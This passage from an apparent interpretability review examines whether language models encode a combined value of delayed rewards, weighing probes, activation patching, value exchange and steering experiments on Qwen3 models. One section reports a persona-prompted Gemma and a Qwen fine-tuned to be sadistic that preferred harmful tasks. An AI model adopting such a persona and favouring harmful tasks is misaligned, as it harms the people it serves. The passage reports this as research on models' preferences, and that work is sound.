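Taking logarithms of V = D(t) × r turns the product into a sum:

log V = log r + log D(t)

Suppose the model represents log r along a direction a in the residual stream and log D(t) along a direction b, where a and b are perpendicular and have length one. A probe with the weights w = a + b then gives

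w·h = log r + log D(t) = log V

For the hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.02 per day, $100 in 30 days has log r = 4.61 and log D = −0.47. These sum to 4.14, the logarithm of the correct value, $62.50. But the probe does this addition, so the model itself may keep amount and delay separate all the way to its answer, as in the tradeoff model, or it may ignore the delay when it chooses.

A probe can predict value from activations even if the model doesn't represent a discount function. Under exponential discounting, log D(t) is t × log δ, so a direction that encodes the delay in days is enough. Under hyperbolic discounting, log D(t) is −log(1 + kt), which a direction that encodes log t can approximate. With k = 0.02 and delays of 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days, log t and log(1 + kt) have a correlation of 0.97. If every amount appears with every delay, a probe that combines log r with log t can explain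 at least 94% of the variation in log V.

*Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reported that language models' hidden states arrange numbers along a compressed line, similar to the logarithmic number line psychologists have proposed for people. Cacioli tested numbers from 1 to 1,000 and durations from one second to one year in two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Logarithmic spacing described the activations better than even spacing for both numbers and durations, at every layer in the second half of both networks. But both models performed at chance when Cacioli asked them to compare durations. A value probe might therefore work well on a model that can't compare delays accurately.

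The same problem affects probes for the comparison between options. log V_later − log V_sooner equals the log ratio of the amounts plus the log ratio of the discount factors. Yuchi and colleagues could read the log ratio of two numbers at the last token, so a probe there might simply add a comparison of amounts to a comparison of delays.

Probes can decode both an impulsive and a patient valuation from a network that uses neither. The two probes may even have different directions only because they weight the same information about delay differently.

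Predicting V instead of log V helps only a little, because a real value signal might be logarithmic too, and the researcher would then wrongly dismiss it. Mazeika and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve often very closely fitted how much models valued different quantities of the same good.

### Offers of equal value

A more direct test uses offers that differ in amount and delay but have the same value. For the chooser with k = 0.02, $62.50 now, $100 in 30 days and $187.50 in 100 days are equally good, because 100/1.6 and 187.50/3 both equal 62.50. If a direction encodes value, the activations for these three offers should project to the same point on it. Halving all the amounts gives three offers worth $31.25 each, which should share a lower point. The test needs this second set because a probe that gives the same reading for every offer would pass on the first set alone.

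The equal-value test detects probes that read only the amount, the delay or the word "now". It does not detect the probe w = a + b, which gives the correct log V for every offer. To rule out that probe, the researcher can train on immediate offers alone, so that the probe cannot learn a weight for delay, and then test on delayed offers. The table shows what a probe trained this way would read, converted to dollars.

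| Signal that the probe has learned | $62.50 now | $100 in 30 days | $187.50 in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 62.50 | 100.00 | 187.50 |
| Value | 62.50 | 62.50 | 62.50 |
| Equal parts log amount and log value | 62.50 | 79.06 | 108.25 |

The last row shows a weakness of this design. An immediate reward keeps its full value, so amount and value are identical in the training offers. If the model represents both, the probe will probably use both, and a model with a value signal could fail the test.

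To keep the probe from relying on dollar amounts, the researcher can train it on immediate offers whose descriptions contain none, such as a bicycle, a concert ticket or a week's holiday. The researcher labels each offer with the immediate cash that the model treats as equally good. If the probe then gives a value of $62.50 for $100 in 30 days, the model itself has most likely combined amount and delay.

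A failure to transfer would be less informative. Yuchi and colleagues found that number probes trained on one notation did much worse on the other, explaining 56% of the variation when transferred one way and 34% the other way. Yet a single probe trained on both notations explained more than 99%. Researchers should therefore also train a probe on a mixture of money and goods, and test it on kinds of goods left out of training, before they conclude that the model has no common value direction.

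Changing the context is another way to distinguish a value signal from a sum of amount and delay codes. The earlier prompt about an urgent bill raised k from 0.02 to 0.054, but the offer was still "$100 in 30 days". If the amount and delay codes stay the same, their sum does too, while a value signal should fall from $62.50 to about $38.

The equal-value offers must come from the model's own choices. For the mixture that is 40% impulsive (k = 0.2) and 60% patient (k = 0.002), the offers equal to $62.50 now are $100.29 in 30 days and $120.41 in 100 days. All three offers would have the same projection onto a direction that encodes the combined value. The impulsive valuation would put the two delayed offers at $14.33 and $5.73, and the patient valuation would put them at $94.61 and $100.34. Finding the impulsive pattern in the output of some components and the patient pattern in the output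 of others would be good evidence for competing systems, provided that the patterns also appear with probes trained without delayed offers.

### Value-like signals in language models

Several groups have found signals in language models that resemble value, but none tested whether the signal combines a reward's amount with its delay. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used delayed rewards, but their probes distinguish short-term from long-term preference and do not estimate what an offer is worth.

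Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, receiving $500,000 or a 10% fall in global poverty. They fitted a utility to each outcome so that the difference between two outcomes' utilities predicted how often the model preferred one outcome to the other. Then they gave the model one outcome at a time and trained linear probes to predict that outcome's utility from the activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Because each prompt contained a single outcome, the probes could not have been detecting a choice the model was about to make. But they report no probe results for delayed rewards, which they used only in the behavioural test that produced GPT-4o's hyperbolic discount curve.

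A utility probe could succeed by recognising topics that the model tends to like. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to do, and fitted utilities to the choices. They trained their probes at the token that ends the user's turn, with one task in the prompt. On tasks left out of training, predicted and fitted utilities correlated at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When a whole topic was left out, such as coding, the correlations fell to 0.83 and 0.87. Probes trained on a text encoder did worse.

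Their strongest evidence comes from changing the model's preferences while keeping the task the same. They compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics. With Gemma in its normal assistant role, the probe scored the harmless tasks 4.52 points higher on average. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful tasks 1.15 points higher, but the text-encoder probe still scored the harmless tasks higher. The urgent-bill test uses the same approach for delayed rewards.

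The probe trained on the assistant also predicted the evil character's preferences across a broad set of tasks, but the correlation was only 0.24. Using the assistant's own preferences as the prediction did worse, with a correlation of −0.15. Probes did not transfer at all between the ordinary Qwen model and a version fine-tuned to be sadistic. Adding the probe's direction to the activations for each task controlled Gemma's choices, but this did not work on Qwen. Gilg and colleagues did not vary delay, since each option was a task to carry out immediately.

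Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a signal that may be too general to count as value. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found the direction along which activations at the last token varied most. At layer 28 of 48, a statement's position on this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's decision. Positions on it also closely matched those on a direction for good and bad words (0.96) and on one for true and false claims about alphabetical order (0.995). All eight models they tested had a similar direction.

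Lu and colleagues describe a direction they call the valence-assent axis, because it tracks both what the model treats as good and what it agrees with. They did not test it with rewards or delays. In a choice about money, a direction like this might represent the value of waiting, or only the model's agreement with the answer it is about to give. The same doubt applies to Gilg and colleagues' preference direction, which also separated true statements from false ones.

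Other researchers have looked for the signals used in reinforcement learning, where value means expected future reward. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would answer a question correctly. Less than 1% of the numbers in the residual stream were enough for this prediction, and the researchers call these "value neurons". When they set the top 1% to zero in layer 2 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its score on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2% to 37.0%. Zeroing random neurons instead gave a score of 77.0%. Scores on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four points.

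They also found "dopamine neurons", which follow the change in expected success from one paragraph of the answer to the next, much as dopamine neurons in the brain respond to reward prediction error.

Value in this experiment means the chance of being right, and the neurons predict it only modestly. They averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Question length alone scored 0.62. Xu and colleagues describe the ablation results as preliminary, partly because different probes might select different neurons.

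The researchers also chose the discount factor themselves, setting it at 0.99999 per token, so a reward 1,000 tokens away keeps 99% of its value. Repeating the training with lower discount factors could show whether individual neurons work on different timescales, as dopamine neurons in mice do. However, a probe could also predict discounted success by adding together separate signals for the answer's expected length and its chance of being right.

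An earlier experiment came closer to testing delayed rewards. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B learn a game by trial and error within its prompt. Each round had two moves. The first never earned a reward but determined which rewards the second could bring. A learning rule that includes future rewards fitted the model's moves better than one that includes only the next reward.

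The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the residual stream as a combination of a few active features. Some features tracked the immediate reward and others the discounted future reward. The highest correlation between a feature and the reward prediction error was 0.58, and switching that feature off made the model play worse.

A learner with a single value signal needs to represent both immediate and future reward, because it updates its estimates by adding the reward it has just received to the discounted value of what comes next. Finding features for both in one network therefore does not show that it has separate impulsive and patient systems. Demircan and colleagues also did not test how the model trades a larger reward against a longer wait. The wait in the two-move game was the same every time. In a second task, the model followed another agent through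 a grid where the distance to the goal varied, but each extra move took away a point, so a longer delay always meant losing more points.

### Combined value or the coming answer

A direction that predicts preferences across many tasks or goods is consistent with both a single value signal and competing systems. If an impulsive and a patient valuation both write to that direction, a probe reads only their sum, which would pass the equal-value test.

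The number of directions that predict preferences also doesn't show whether a model has a single value signal or competing systems. Gilg and colleagues found multiple perpendicular directions that all predicted the same preferences, and they don't claim that their direction is unique.

At the last token, a value signal is also hard to distinguish from the answer. On the single-value account, the answer depends only on the difference in value between the options, so a probe for either one also detects the other. Researchers can separate the answer from the value of one option by changing both offers. For the chooser with k = 0.02, the later reward is worth $12.50 more than the immediate one whether the choice is between $50 now and $100 in 30 days or between $100 now and $180 in 30 days. A code for the answer should be the same in both choices, while a signal for the value of the later option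 should rise from $62.50 to $112.50. Researchers can also ask which offer the model would turn down, which reverses the answer but should leave the values unchanged.

Reading the first option at its last token avoids the problem, because the model has not yet seen the alternative. But a model may value an offer differently when it has nothing to compare it with. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various amounts of money. When two of the models rated each amount in a separate prompt, their ratings grew roughly as the amount to the power of 0.2, so ten times the money was rated only 1.6 times as good. When they rated all the amounts in one prompt, the power was between 0.87 and 0.98, close to a straight line. Marks and Vollberg did not vary delay, and they studied written ratings,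 which did not reliably explain the models' choices better than the amounts of money did.

If activations behave in the same way, this could distort a test for competing systems. Suppose a model with k = 0.02 raises each amount to the power of 0.2 before discounting it. When $100 in 30 days appears alone, its value is 100^0.2/1.6, equal to that of $9.54 now. A researcher who expected $62.50 might mistake this for an impulsive valuation, even though the model has only one value signal and has not yet processed the other offer. Researchers should therefore also apply the same probe to each offer when it is listed second, after the model has processed the alternative.

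## Locating the computation by activation patching

Activation patching tests whether the information that probes can read from a model affects its choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used it on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model that picks whichever option comes first at some deadlines. They found that a few layers in the upper half of the network carry most of the effect of a deadline on the model's choices. They did not test whether these layers compute value, but one of their comparisons comes close to addressing whether the model uses a single value signal or competing systems.

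### Patching in both directions

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes patching as running the model three times, once on each of two prompts and once with an activation copied from one prompt's run into the other's. In the earlier example, the choice was between $50 now and $100 later, with a delay of 30 days in the first prompt and 300 days in the second. Researchers usually call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted.

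Copying from clean to corrupted can restore the original choice, and copying the other way can disrupt it. If y is the difference in log-probability between the two answers, Rios-Sialer and colleagues calculate

restoration = (y_patched − y_corrupted) / (y_clean − y_corrupted)

disruption = (y_clean − y_patched) / (y_clean − y_corrupted)

Suppose y is +1.5 on the clean 30-day prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted 300-day prompt, a gap of 2.5. If patching a clean activation into the corrupted run raises y to 0, it restores 40% of the gap. If the reverse patch lowers y on the clean run to −0.5, it disrupts 80%. These percentages don't show that the component is necessary but not sufficient for patience, because with the labels swapped, the same patches would give 80% restoration and 40% disruption. Neither delay is the correct one, so researchers should report what they copied ("30 days into 300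 days") and avoid drawing conclusions from the labels.

The score also requires the two prompts to produce different values of y. For the chooser with k = 0.02, $100 in 30 days and $187.50 in 100 days are equally good, so if the prompts differ only in which of these they offer, the effects of amount and delay cancel and the score divides by zero. If the effects only partly cancel, a patch that carries only the amount can score above 100% because the delay no longer offsets it. Researchers should therefore change the amount in one set of pairs and the delay in another. A component that carries an option's combined value should affect y in both sets, while one that carries only the delay should affect it only in the set where the delay changes.

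Because the model answers with a letter, the researcher also needs pairs of prompts that swap the order of the options. Suppose the later reward is option b in the first prompt and option a in the second, and the model chooses to wait in both. The researcher copies an activation from the first run into the second. The answer stays a if the activation carries a signal for waiting, but changes to b, the sooner $50, if it carries a signal for the letter b.

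Scoring the rival answers separately also helps. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) added up the probabilities of the continuations that fit each meaning of an idiom and measured how a patch changed each total. In a delay choice, separate scores would show whether a component promotes waiting or only suppresses the sooner reward.

### How a deadline changes Qwen3's choice

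Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe one pair of prompts in detail. Both ask the head of a household to choose between $20,000 in 6 months and $500,000 in 10 years. One also has a 24-token section asking for the option with the greatest benefit over 8 months. The model chooses the $20,000 with this section and the $500,000 without it.

The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token before the answer letter from the prompt with the deadline into the prompt without it. This closed about 10% of the gap at layer 20 and nearly all of it at layer 24. Elsewhere, the paper reports a jump to about 50% at layer 19 for the same pair, so the layer where the effect starts is uncertain. The copied vector contains everything that earlier layers wrote at that position, so from some layer onwards the patch transfers a finished answer. The result at layer 24 therefore does not mean that layer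 24 makes the choice.

Halfway through this transition, the model became much less certain of its next token, as if it were choosing among about four equally likely tokens. The researchers interpret this as a moment when the model has abandoned one answer but not yet committed to the other. However, a model torn between only two letters could be no more uncertain than if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so the patched model must have given substantial probability to other tokens as well. Part of the effect may therefore be damage from combining two incompatible runs, and the increased uncertainty is not good evidence of a conflict between two valuations.

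When individual positions were patched, corrupting the residual stream had the most effect at the deadline's tokens, and restoring it had the most effect about 30 tokens later, just before the answer. Attention had almost all of its effect at the later position, which suggests that it retrieves the deadline when the model is about to answer. However, the prompts differ in length, and the alignment matched the deadline's tokens with part of the instructions in the shorter prompt. Corrupting those positions therefore removed the deadline and also inserted unrelated text.

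For the main experiment, the researchers selected 71 prompt pairs whose tokens could be aligned and whose two prompts produced clearly different answers. This time they patched the output of a whole attention block or MLP in one layer. Attention in layer 24 had the largest effect, and corrupting it removed about 56% of the gap. Attention in layer 21 and the MLPs in layers 35 and 31 came next, with scores of about 0.31, 0.27 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Corrupting either attention layer had much more effect than restoring it, as expected if the answer needs several components together. The 8-month example showed the opposite imbalance, with restoring taking effect one or two layers before corrupting.

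Each of these four components is a whole block, which is too coarse to separate an impulsive system from a patient one. An attention block contains many heads, and if one head carried an impulsive valuation and another a patient one, this experiment would have changed both at once. The four scores also don't show whether the components act separately. Attention in layer 24 can read what layer 21 wrote, so the two may be consecutive steps in one calculation. To test this, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, in which the researcher lets a changed component affect only one chosen later component. If layer 21 matters only through its effect on layer 24, the two layers are steps in the same calculation.

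Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked at individual heads with a method that estimates the effect of patching from gradients, which takes less compute than patching itself. The prompts contrasted short- and long-term options, such as products to ship this quarter and technologies that matter in 20 years. The highest-scoring heads for the short-term answer were concentrated in layer 24 and those for the long-term answer nearer layer 22, with little overlap between the very top of the two lists. The competing-systems account predicts a separation like this, but a network with one value per option could also produce it, because it must still compute a score for each answer and could use different heads to do so. The options did not include amounts of money, and the researchers consider the scores of individual components too noisy to rely on, since none accounted for more than about 1% of the total.

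The gradient method also found attention that appeared to push against the rest. On the money prompts, attention in layers 20 to 24 had positive scores of up to about 65, while attention in layer 25 scored about −37. The researchers do not interpret this as a causal effect. Even if later tests confirmed the opposing effect, it would not have to come from a second, competing valuation. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers have found heads that consistently work against the right answer in circuits that have nothing to do with value.

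### How specific the location is

Rios-Sialer and colleagues emphasise that probes, gradient estimates and patching all point to layers 17 to 35. That is more than half of the network's 36 layers, so the agreement is not very specific. Every method except probing also identified attention in layer 24, and this agreement is more informative.

The probe's accuracy of 99.2% at layer 26 comes from a different task. The researchers trained it on the wording of options such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and "Culture-building and capability development", which contain no amounts, delays or time words. They tested it on 60 pairs, so it misclassified one option out of 120. It was also more than 95% accurate on options with explicit time words. This is good evidence that the model has a general code for short- and long-term content. However, the labels described the options, not the model's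 choices, so the result doesn't show that the model prefers either kind. Accuracy was already about 80% at layer 0, which suggests that simple differences in wording account for much of it.

Attention in layer 24 also mattered in a task with no rewards to choose between. The model classified a goal as short-term or long-term, such as cooking a warm dinner for the family or becoming a top chef in the city. The researchers patched activations between 160 pairs of goals. At the last token, restoration rose from below 10% to about 80% between layers 20 and 27, and layer 24 again had the strongest attention effect. The layer may therefore carry judgments about time in general, or it may only move answers to the position where the model gives them.

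The signal mentioned earlier for the reliability of a chain of reasoning is unrelated but is in the same region. Probes detected deliberate errors in chains of arithmetic with about 95% accuracy in layers 19 to 31, including at the tokens between the user's turn and the model's answer.

### From a graded deadline to a choice between two options

The researchers also examined how the representation changes just before the model answers. They ran 4,588 money prompts with 17 deadline settings, from none to 500 years, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. At the marker that ends the user's turn, the activations were ordered by deadline, from seconds to centuries, and prompts that would lead to the sooner reward overlapped with those that would lead to the later one. Three tokens later, at the word "assistant", the two groups were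 clearly separate. The output of the attention blocks changed gradually over the tokens in between, so Rios-Sialer and colleagues concluded that attention turns a graded representation of the deadline into a binary preference.

Both accounts predict some shift of this kind, because the model has to turn either a single value signal or the combined output of two systems into one of two letters. To distinguish the accounts, researchers would need to know what the graded code represents before the shift. Here it represents the deadline stated in the prompt, not the delay or value of a particular reward.

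The evidence for the timing is also incomplete. At the line break after "assistant", the two groups were already separate in layer 0. The model can't have made its choice by then, since the first layer receives only the tokens' initial vectors. The deadline strongly affects this model's choices, so the separation probably reflects the wording of the deadline. The same may be partly true at "assistant", where the separation also begins in early layers. The researchers call the whole analysis descriptive and did not test statistically whether the groups were distinct.

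The main direction for the deadline changed sign between positions in the prompt, so short deadlines were at the negative end in one place and at the positive end in another. A direction found at one token may therefore mean something else at the next, and researchers need to check a candidate value direction at every position where they plan to use it.

### The same search in larger and smaller models

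Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeated the patching on nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models have different numbers of layers, so the researchers compared them by relative depth. In every model, patching the residual stream restored half of the gap at 65% to 70% of the network's depth and all of it by 80%. Attention had its largest effect at 60% to 70% depth, a range that includes layer 24 of the 4-billion-parameter model.

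The best single attention block restored about 90% of the gap in models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, but only 18% to 30% in models with 4 billion or more. MLPs never restored more than 40%, and their effect was spread over many layers. The researchers conclude that larger models distribute the computation more widely.

The high scores in the smallest models may be misleading. If a model barely distinguishes the two prompts, the gap between their log-probability differences is tiny, and a meaningless change can look like a large effect. With a gap of 0.1, a patch that moves the log-probability difference by 0.09 scores 90%. The researchers did not select new prompts for each model, and they warn against relying on the heights of these curves. The relative depth is more trustworthy, though all nine models belong to one family and may share it because of how their developer trained them.

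As models grow and the computation spreads across more components, patching one component at a time becomes less useful for distinguishing a single value signal from competing systems. Low scores for every component are consistent with both a single value that many layers build up together and two valuations that each use many layers.

### Choices with and without a stated deadline

The result most relevant to the dispute comes from splitting the 71 pairs by whether the prompts stated a deadline. In 57 pairs, both prompts did. In 10, neither did, so the model followed its default preference. The other four compared a prompt with a deadline to one without, as in the 8-month example. The paper introduces this analysis by saying that all its earlier patching made this last kind of comparison, but by its own count only these four pairs did. The ranking of components was based mostly on pairs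 that compared one deadline with another.

Patching the MLPs raised the model's uncertainty to the equivalent of about four equally likely tokens when both prompts had deadlines, but to only about 1.4 without deadlines. Corrupting attention had one sharp effect at layers 21 and 22 without deadlines, and a more spread-out effect with them. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the default preference depends mainly on attention in these two layers, and that the choice also depends on the MLPs when a deadline is stated.

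One could interpret this as two mechanisms, a default process that chooses with little help from the MLPs and a second process that takes part when the prompt gives a reason to override the default. Some dual-process theories describe people similarly, as having an automatic response and a deliberate correction. The roles are reversed here, though, because the default process chose the later reward 96% of the time in the deadline test and the second process made the model take the money sooner. A defender of competing systems could reply that the theory does not depend on which process is the default. A more serious problem is that neither process has been shown to weigh amount against delay, since the model can apply a deadline just by comparing two dates.

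The other interpretation is one mechanism with an extra input. A model with a single value signal could handle a deadline T as follows:

V = D(t) × r if t ≤ T, and V = 0 otherwise

With a deadline of 8 months, the $500,000 in 10 years is worth nothing, so the model takes the $20,000. The discount function D stays the same. The MLPs would be needed to compare "8 months" with "6 months" and "10 years", and attention would carry the result to the answer as it does without a deadline. This explains why attention in neighbouring layers matters in both conditions and why the MLPs matter more in one. It is also the simpler explanation because it requires nothing beyond the single-value account, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

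The difference may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers used only ten pairs, and they measured uncertainty over the whole vocabulary, which can rise without any change in the preference between the two rewards. They also did not adjust this measure for how far apart the two original runs were. If prompts without deadlines produce more similar activations, copying activations between them will change the output less, whichever components the model uses.

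A different kind of constraint would help separate the interpretations. For example, the prompt could say that the $500,000 investment is open only to residents of another country. If the same MLPs become important, they process constraints in general, and their role under a deadline is not evidence for a second system of time preference.

These experiments change the deadline, not the discount rate, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about discounting. Reward size barely affected this model's choices over the range tested, so there was little sign of a value signal. The next experiment therefore needs a model whose choices depend on both amount and delay.

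### Exchanging value between two options

None of these experiments changed an option's value while leaving its amount and delay alone. To do this, a researcher needs a candidate value signal, such as a direction w, of length one, that a probe has identified at the last token of each option. If h₁ and h₂ are the residual streams at those two tokens, the researcher exchanges only the parts that lie along w:

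h₁′ = h₁ + (w·h₂ − w·h₁)w

h₂′ = h₂ + (w·h₁ − w·h₂)w

The prompt and the rest of both vectors stay the same.

The researcher first exchanges the activations along w between two options of equal value. For the chooser with k = 0.02, these could be $62.50 now and $100 in 30 days. If w carries value, the activations along it should be the same for both options, so exchanging them should change nothing. A direction that the model ignores would also pass this test, so the researcher repeats it with options of unequal value, such as $50 now and $100 in 30 days. To the model, the delayed option is worth $12.50 more than the immediate one before the exchange and should be worth $12.50 less after it. If each dollar of value moves the log-probability difference by 0.1, the difference should go from +1.25 to −1.25, averaged over both orders of the options.

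The table shows what should happen when the researcher swaps different kinds of signal. Each number is the change in the second option's advantage, in dollars of value. The first three rows describe the single-value chooser. The last two describe the chooser that is 40% impulsive and 60% patient. This chooser values $62.32 now the same as $100 in 30 days, so those rows use $62.32 instead of $62.50.

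| Signal exchanged | $62.50 now or $100 in 30 days | $100 or $200, both in 30 days | $100 in 180 days or $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined value | 0 | −125 | −82 |
| Amount only | −61 | −125 | 0 |
| Delay only | +61 | 0 | −82 |
| Impulsive valuation | +38 | −11 | −9 |
| Patient valuation | −38 | −113 | −25 |

If the model uses a single value signal, researchers should find a signal that behaves like the top row. Exchanging it between two options has no effect when they have equal value, however much their amounts and delays differ, and reverses the model's preference when their values are unequal. If the model has competing systems, researchers should find two signals that move the choice in opposite directions when the options have equal value. Immediate money scores much higher on the impulsive valuation than delayed money of the same overall value, so giving the immediate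 option's score to the delayed option makes the model wait.

A network with a single value signal still needs separate codes for amount and delay, and exchanging these codes between equally valued options also moves the choice in opposite directions. Researchers can use the other two columns to distinguish these codes from valuations. Exchanging an amount code has no effect when the amounts are the same, and exchanging a delay code has no effect when the delays are the same, but exchanging a valuation has an effect in both cases. Finding codes for amount and delay but no combined signal would make the tradeoff model more plausible, though the search may have missed a signal that doesn't lie along one direction.

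A signal that matches the top row would rule out systems that stay separate until the answer. The model could still have two valuations that both write to w, because exchanging w exchanges their sum. To look for them, researchers would have to repeat the exchange on the output of each head and MLP that writes to w.

If they find two candidate valuations, they should also exchange both in the same run. Kadu and colleagues propose a four-point contrast for such cases:

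T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

Here Y is the log-probability difference, u and v stand for changing the first and second signals, and 0 means holding a signal at its original value. Holding a signal matters because a later component may otherwise recalculate its output from the changed earlier one. For the 40% mixture and options of equal value, exchanging the signals separately has effects of +38 and −38, and exchanging both has no effect, so T is zero and the two valuations add. If the stronger system instead took over the choice completely, T would generally differ from zero.

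Several of this experiment's predictions are that patching will have no effect, which is hard to establish. Kadu and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance how small an effect must be to count as none, and to measure numerical noise by running the same inputs in different batches. In their study, only 111 of 268 control measurements were more than ten times the noise. They also found that an average can hide exceptions. In the GPT-2 circuit where the later head's effect typically changed by only 2.62%, the largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. For a value signal, researchers should therefore report both the average and the largest change between equal options, in raw log-probability, because the normalised score needs a gap that equal options don't have.

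The exchange can also fail for reasons unrelated to either account. The words "$100" and "30 days" are still in the prompt, so later layers may recalculate the original value and overwrite the new one. To prevent this, the researcher can repeat the exchange at every layer from the first one where the signal appears. To control for general damage, the researcher can also move the activations the same distance along a random direction. If this changes the choice about as much as exchanging the candidate signal does, the experiment has not found a value signal.

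## Steering and disabling components to test for separate systems

Steering can push a signal beyond its usual range and ablation can remove it, whereas activation patching can only insert activations that another prompt produces. After steering or ablating, researchers can measure the model's patience at many delays. If the model has competing systems, one intervention should make it more patient and another less patient, and in both cases the remaining system should still produce orderly choices.

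### Steering Qwen3-32B along one direction

Michal Mráz and Justin Shenk ran the steering experiment described earlier, *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, on a model with 32 billion parameters and 64 layers. They switched off its written reasoning. To build the direction, they used 400 questions that each had a short-term and a long-term answer. For a question about planning a project, the answers were what the team could deliver in the next 30 days and what position it wanted in 10 years. They ran the model on each question with each answer, averaged the residual stream over the answer's tokens, and subtracted one mean from the other:

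v = μ_long − μ_short

As a probe on new questions, this direction classified up to 96% of answers correctly, but accuracy fell to 77% when the answers contained no explicit time words. For steering, the researchers scaled the direction v to length one and added αv at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generated. A positive α pushes the model towards long-term answers and a negative α towards short-term ones.

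The money test used 768 prompts, each offering one amount now or another after a delay. The prompts combined 12 delays, from an hour to ten years, with eight ratios of the later amount to the immediate one, from 1 to 100. Eight scale factors varied the immediate amount between $30 and $800 without changing the ratio. For each delay, Mráz and Shenk estimated the indifference multiplier, the ratio at which the model is equally likely to wait or to take the money now. The table gives this multiplier, averaged across delays, for steering at layer 40.

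| Steering strength | Mean indifference multiplier | Share of answers choosing the later reward |
|---|---|---|
| −128 | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| 0 | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| +128 | 1.12 | 80.4% |

Without steering, the model chose to wait only if the later amount was at least 2.67 times the immediate one. Steering towards the short term tripled this multiplier, and steering towards the long term brought it close to 1, so the model waited for almost any gain. At a delay of ten years, the model steered towards the short term turned down even 100 times the immediate amount, while the model steered towards the long term accepted less than twice that amount. The two multipliers therefore differ by a factor of more than 56, which is a lower limit because the test offered nothing above 100 times the immediate amount.

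As a control, the researchers steered with random vectors of the same length as v and perpendicular to it. With v, the mean multiplier under negative steering was 4.55 to 14.46 times the mean under positive steering across the seven layers they tried. With the random vectors, the ratio ranged from 0.39 to 1.69, so the effect sometimes had the opposite sign. The large shifts therefore depend on the vector's direction and not only on its length.

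The direction's meaning is less clear. Mráz and Shenk warn that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, so v may encode a general style of answer. Their results by layer add to this concern. Steering at layer 44 had the largest effect on new questions of the kind used to build v, with long-term choices going from 34% under negative steering to 93% under positive steering. But when the researchers repeated the money test with randomly sampled answers, layer 44 had the smallest effect of the seven layers. Its multipliers differed by a factor of 4.3, compared with 13.8 at layer 32. Different parts of v may therefore affect how the model talks about the future and how it makes choices about money.

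### Why one effective direction fits both accounts

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also steered with a single vector, in the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They built it from 300 pairs of answers without time words, using activations from layer 26, where their probe was most accurate. They added it at every token position in layers 19 to 27 and measured the probability the model assigned to the long-term and short-term answers to 20 new questions. The best result came at layer 22 with a strength of 50, where the log-probability difference in favour of the long-term answer rose from 0.17 to 1.39. The researchers report this increase as an odds ratio of 3.39 (e^1.22). Because they averaged the log-probability over the tokens in each answer, this does not mean that the model chose the long-term answer 3.39 times as often.

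At a strength of 20, the same vector raised the score to 0.72 when added at layer 21 but only to 0.40 at layer 26, the layer it came from. This may be because layer 26 is too late in the model. In the patching experiments, attention in layer 24 mattered most for the effect of a deadline, and a vector added at layer 26 can't influence that step. Steering can therefore work poorly at a layer where a preference can be read well.

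Neither experiment can show how many systems the vector affected, because the difference between two averages is always one vector, however many systems contributed to it. If a model had an impulsive system that writes along a direction i and a patient system that writes along a direction p, long-term answers would have more of p and less of i. Subtracting the short-term average from the long-term average would then give a vector close to p − i, and adding that vector would strengthen the patient system and weaken the impulsive one at once. In a model with one value signal, the same procedure might find a direction that lowers the discount rate or increases the value of the later option.

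To find a second system, researchers would need a second vector that affects choices differently. They could, for example, compare how the effect of steering with each vector changes with the length of the delay.

### Beta and delta in the steering curves

In the beta-delta model, a chooser is indifferent between x now and y after a delay t when βδ^t × y = x. The indifference multiplier is therefore

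m(t) = y/x = 1/(βδ^t)

If m₋ is the multiplier under negative steering and m₊ the one under positive steering, their ratio is

m₋(t)/m₊(t) = (β₊/β₋) × (δ₊/δ₋)^t

A change in β multiplies m by the same factor at every delay, while a change in δ has almost no effect at a delay of one hour and a very large effect at ten years. The table compares these two changes with a higher k in a single hyperbola and a higher impulsive weight in the earlier mixture of k = 0.2 and k = 0.002. Each change is just large enough to double the multiplier at one year.

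| Change | 1 day | 30 days | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β halved | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| δ lowered | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.00 | 1,024 |
| Single hyperbola, k raised from 0.02 to 0.043 | 1.02 | 1.43 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| Mixture, impulsive weight raised from 0.40 to 0.71 | 1.06 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.04 |

For Qwen3-32B, the median ratio across the 12 delays was 4.90, but the ratio at ten years was more than 56. If steering had changed only β, the two would have been equal. Mráz and Shenk also report that most of the shift occurs at long delays, so steering did more than change β.

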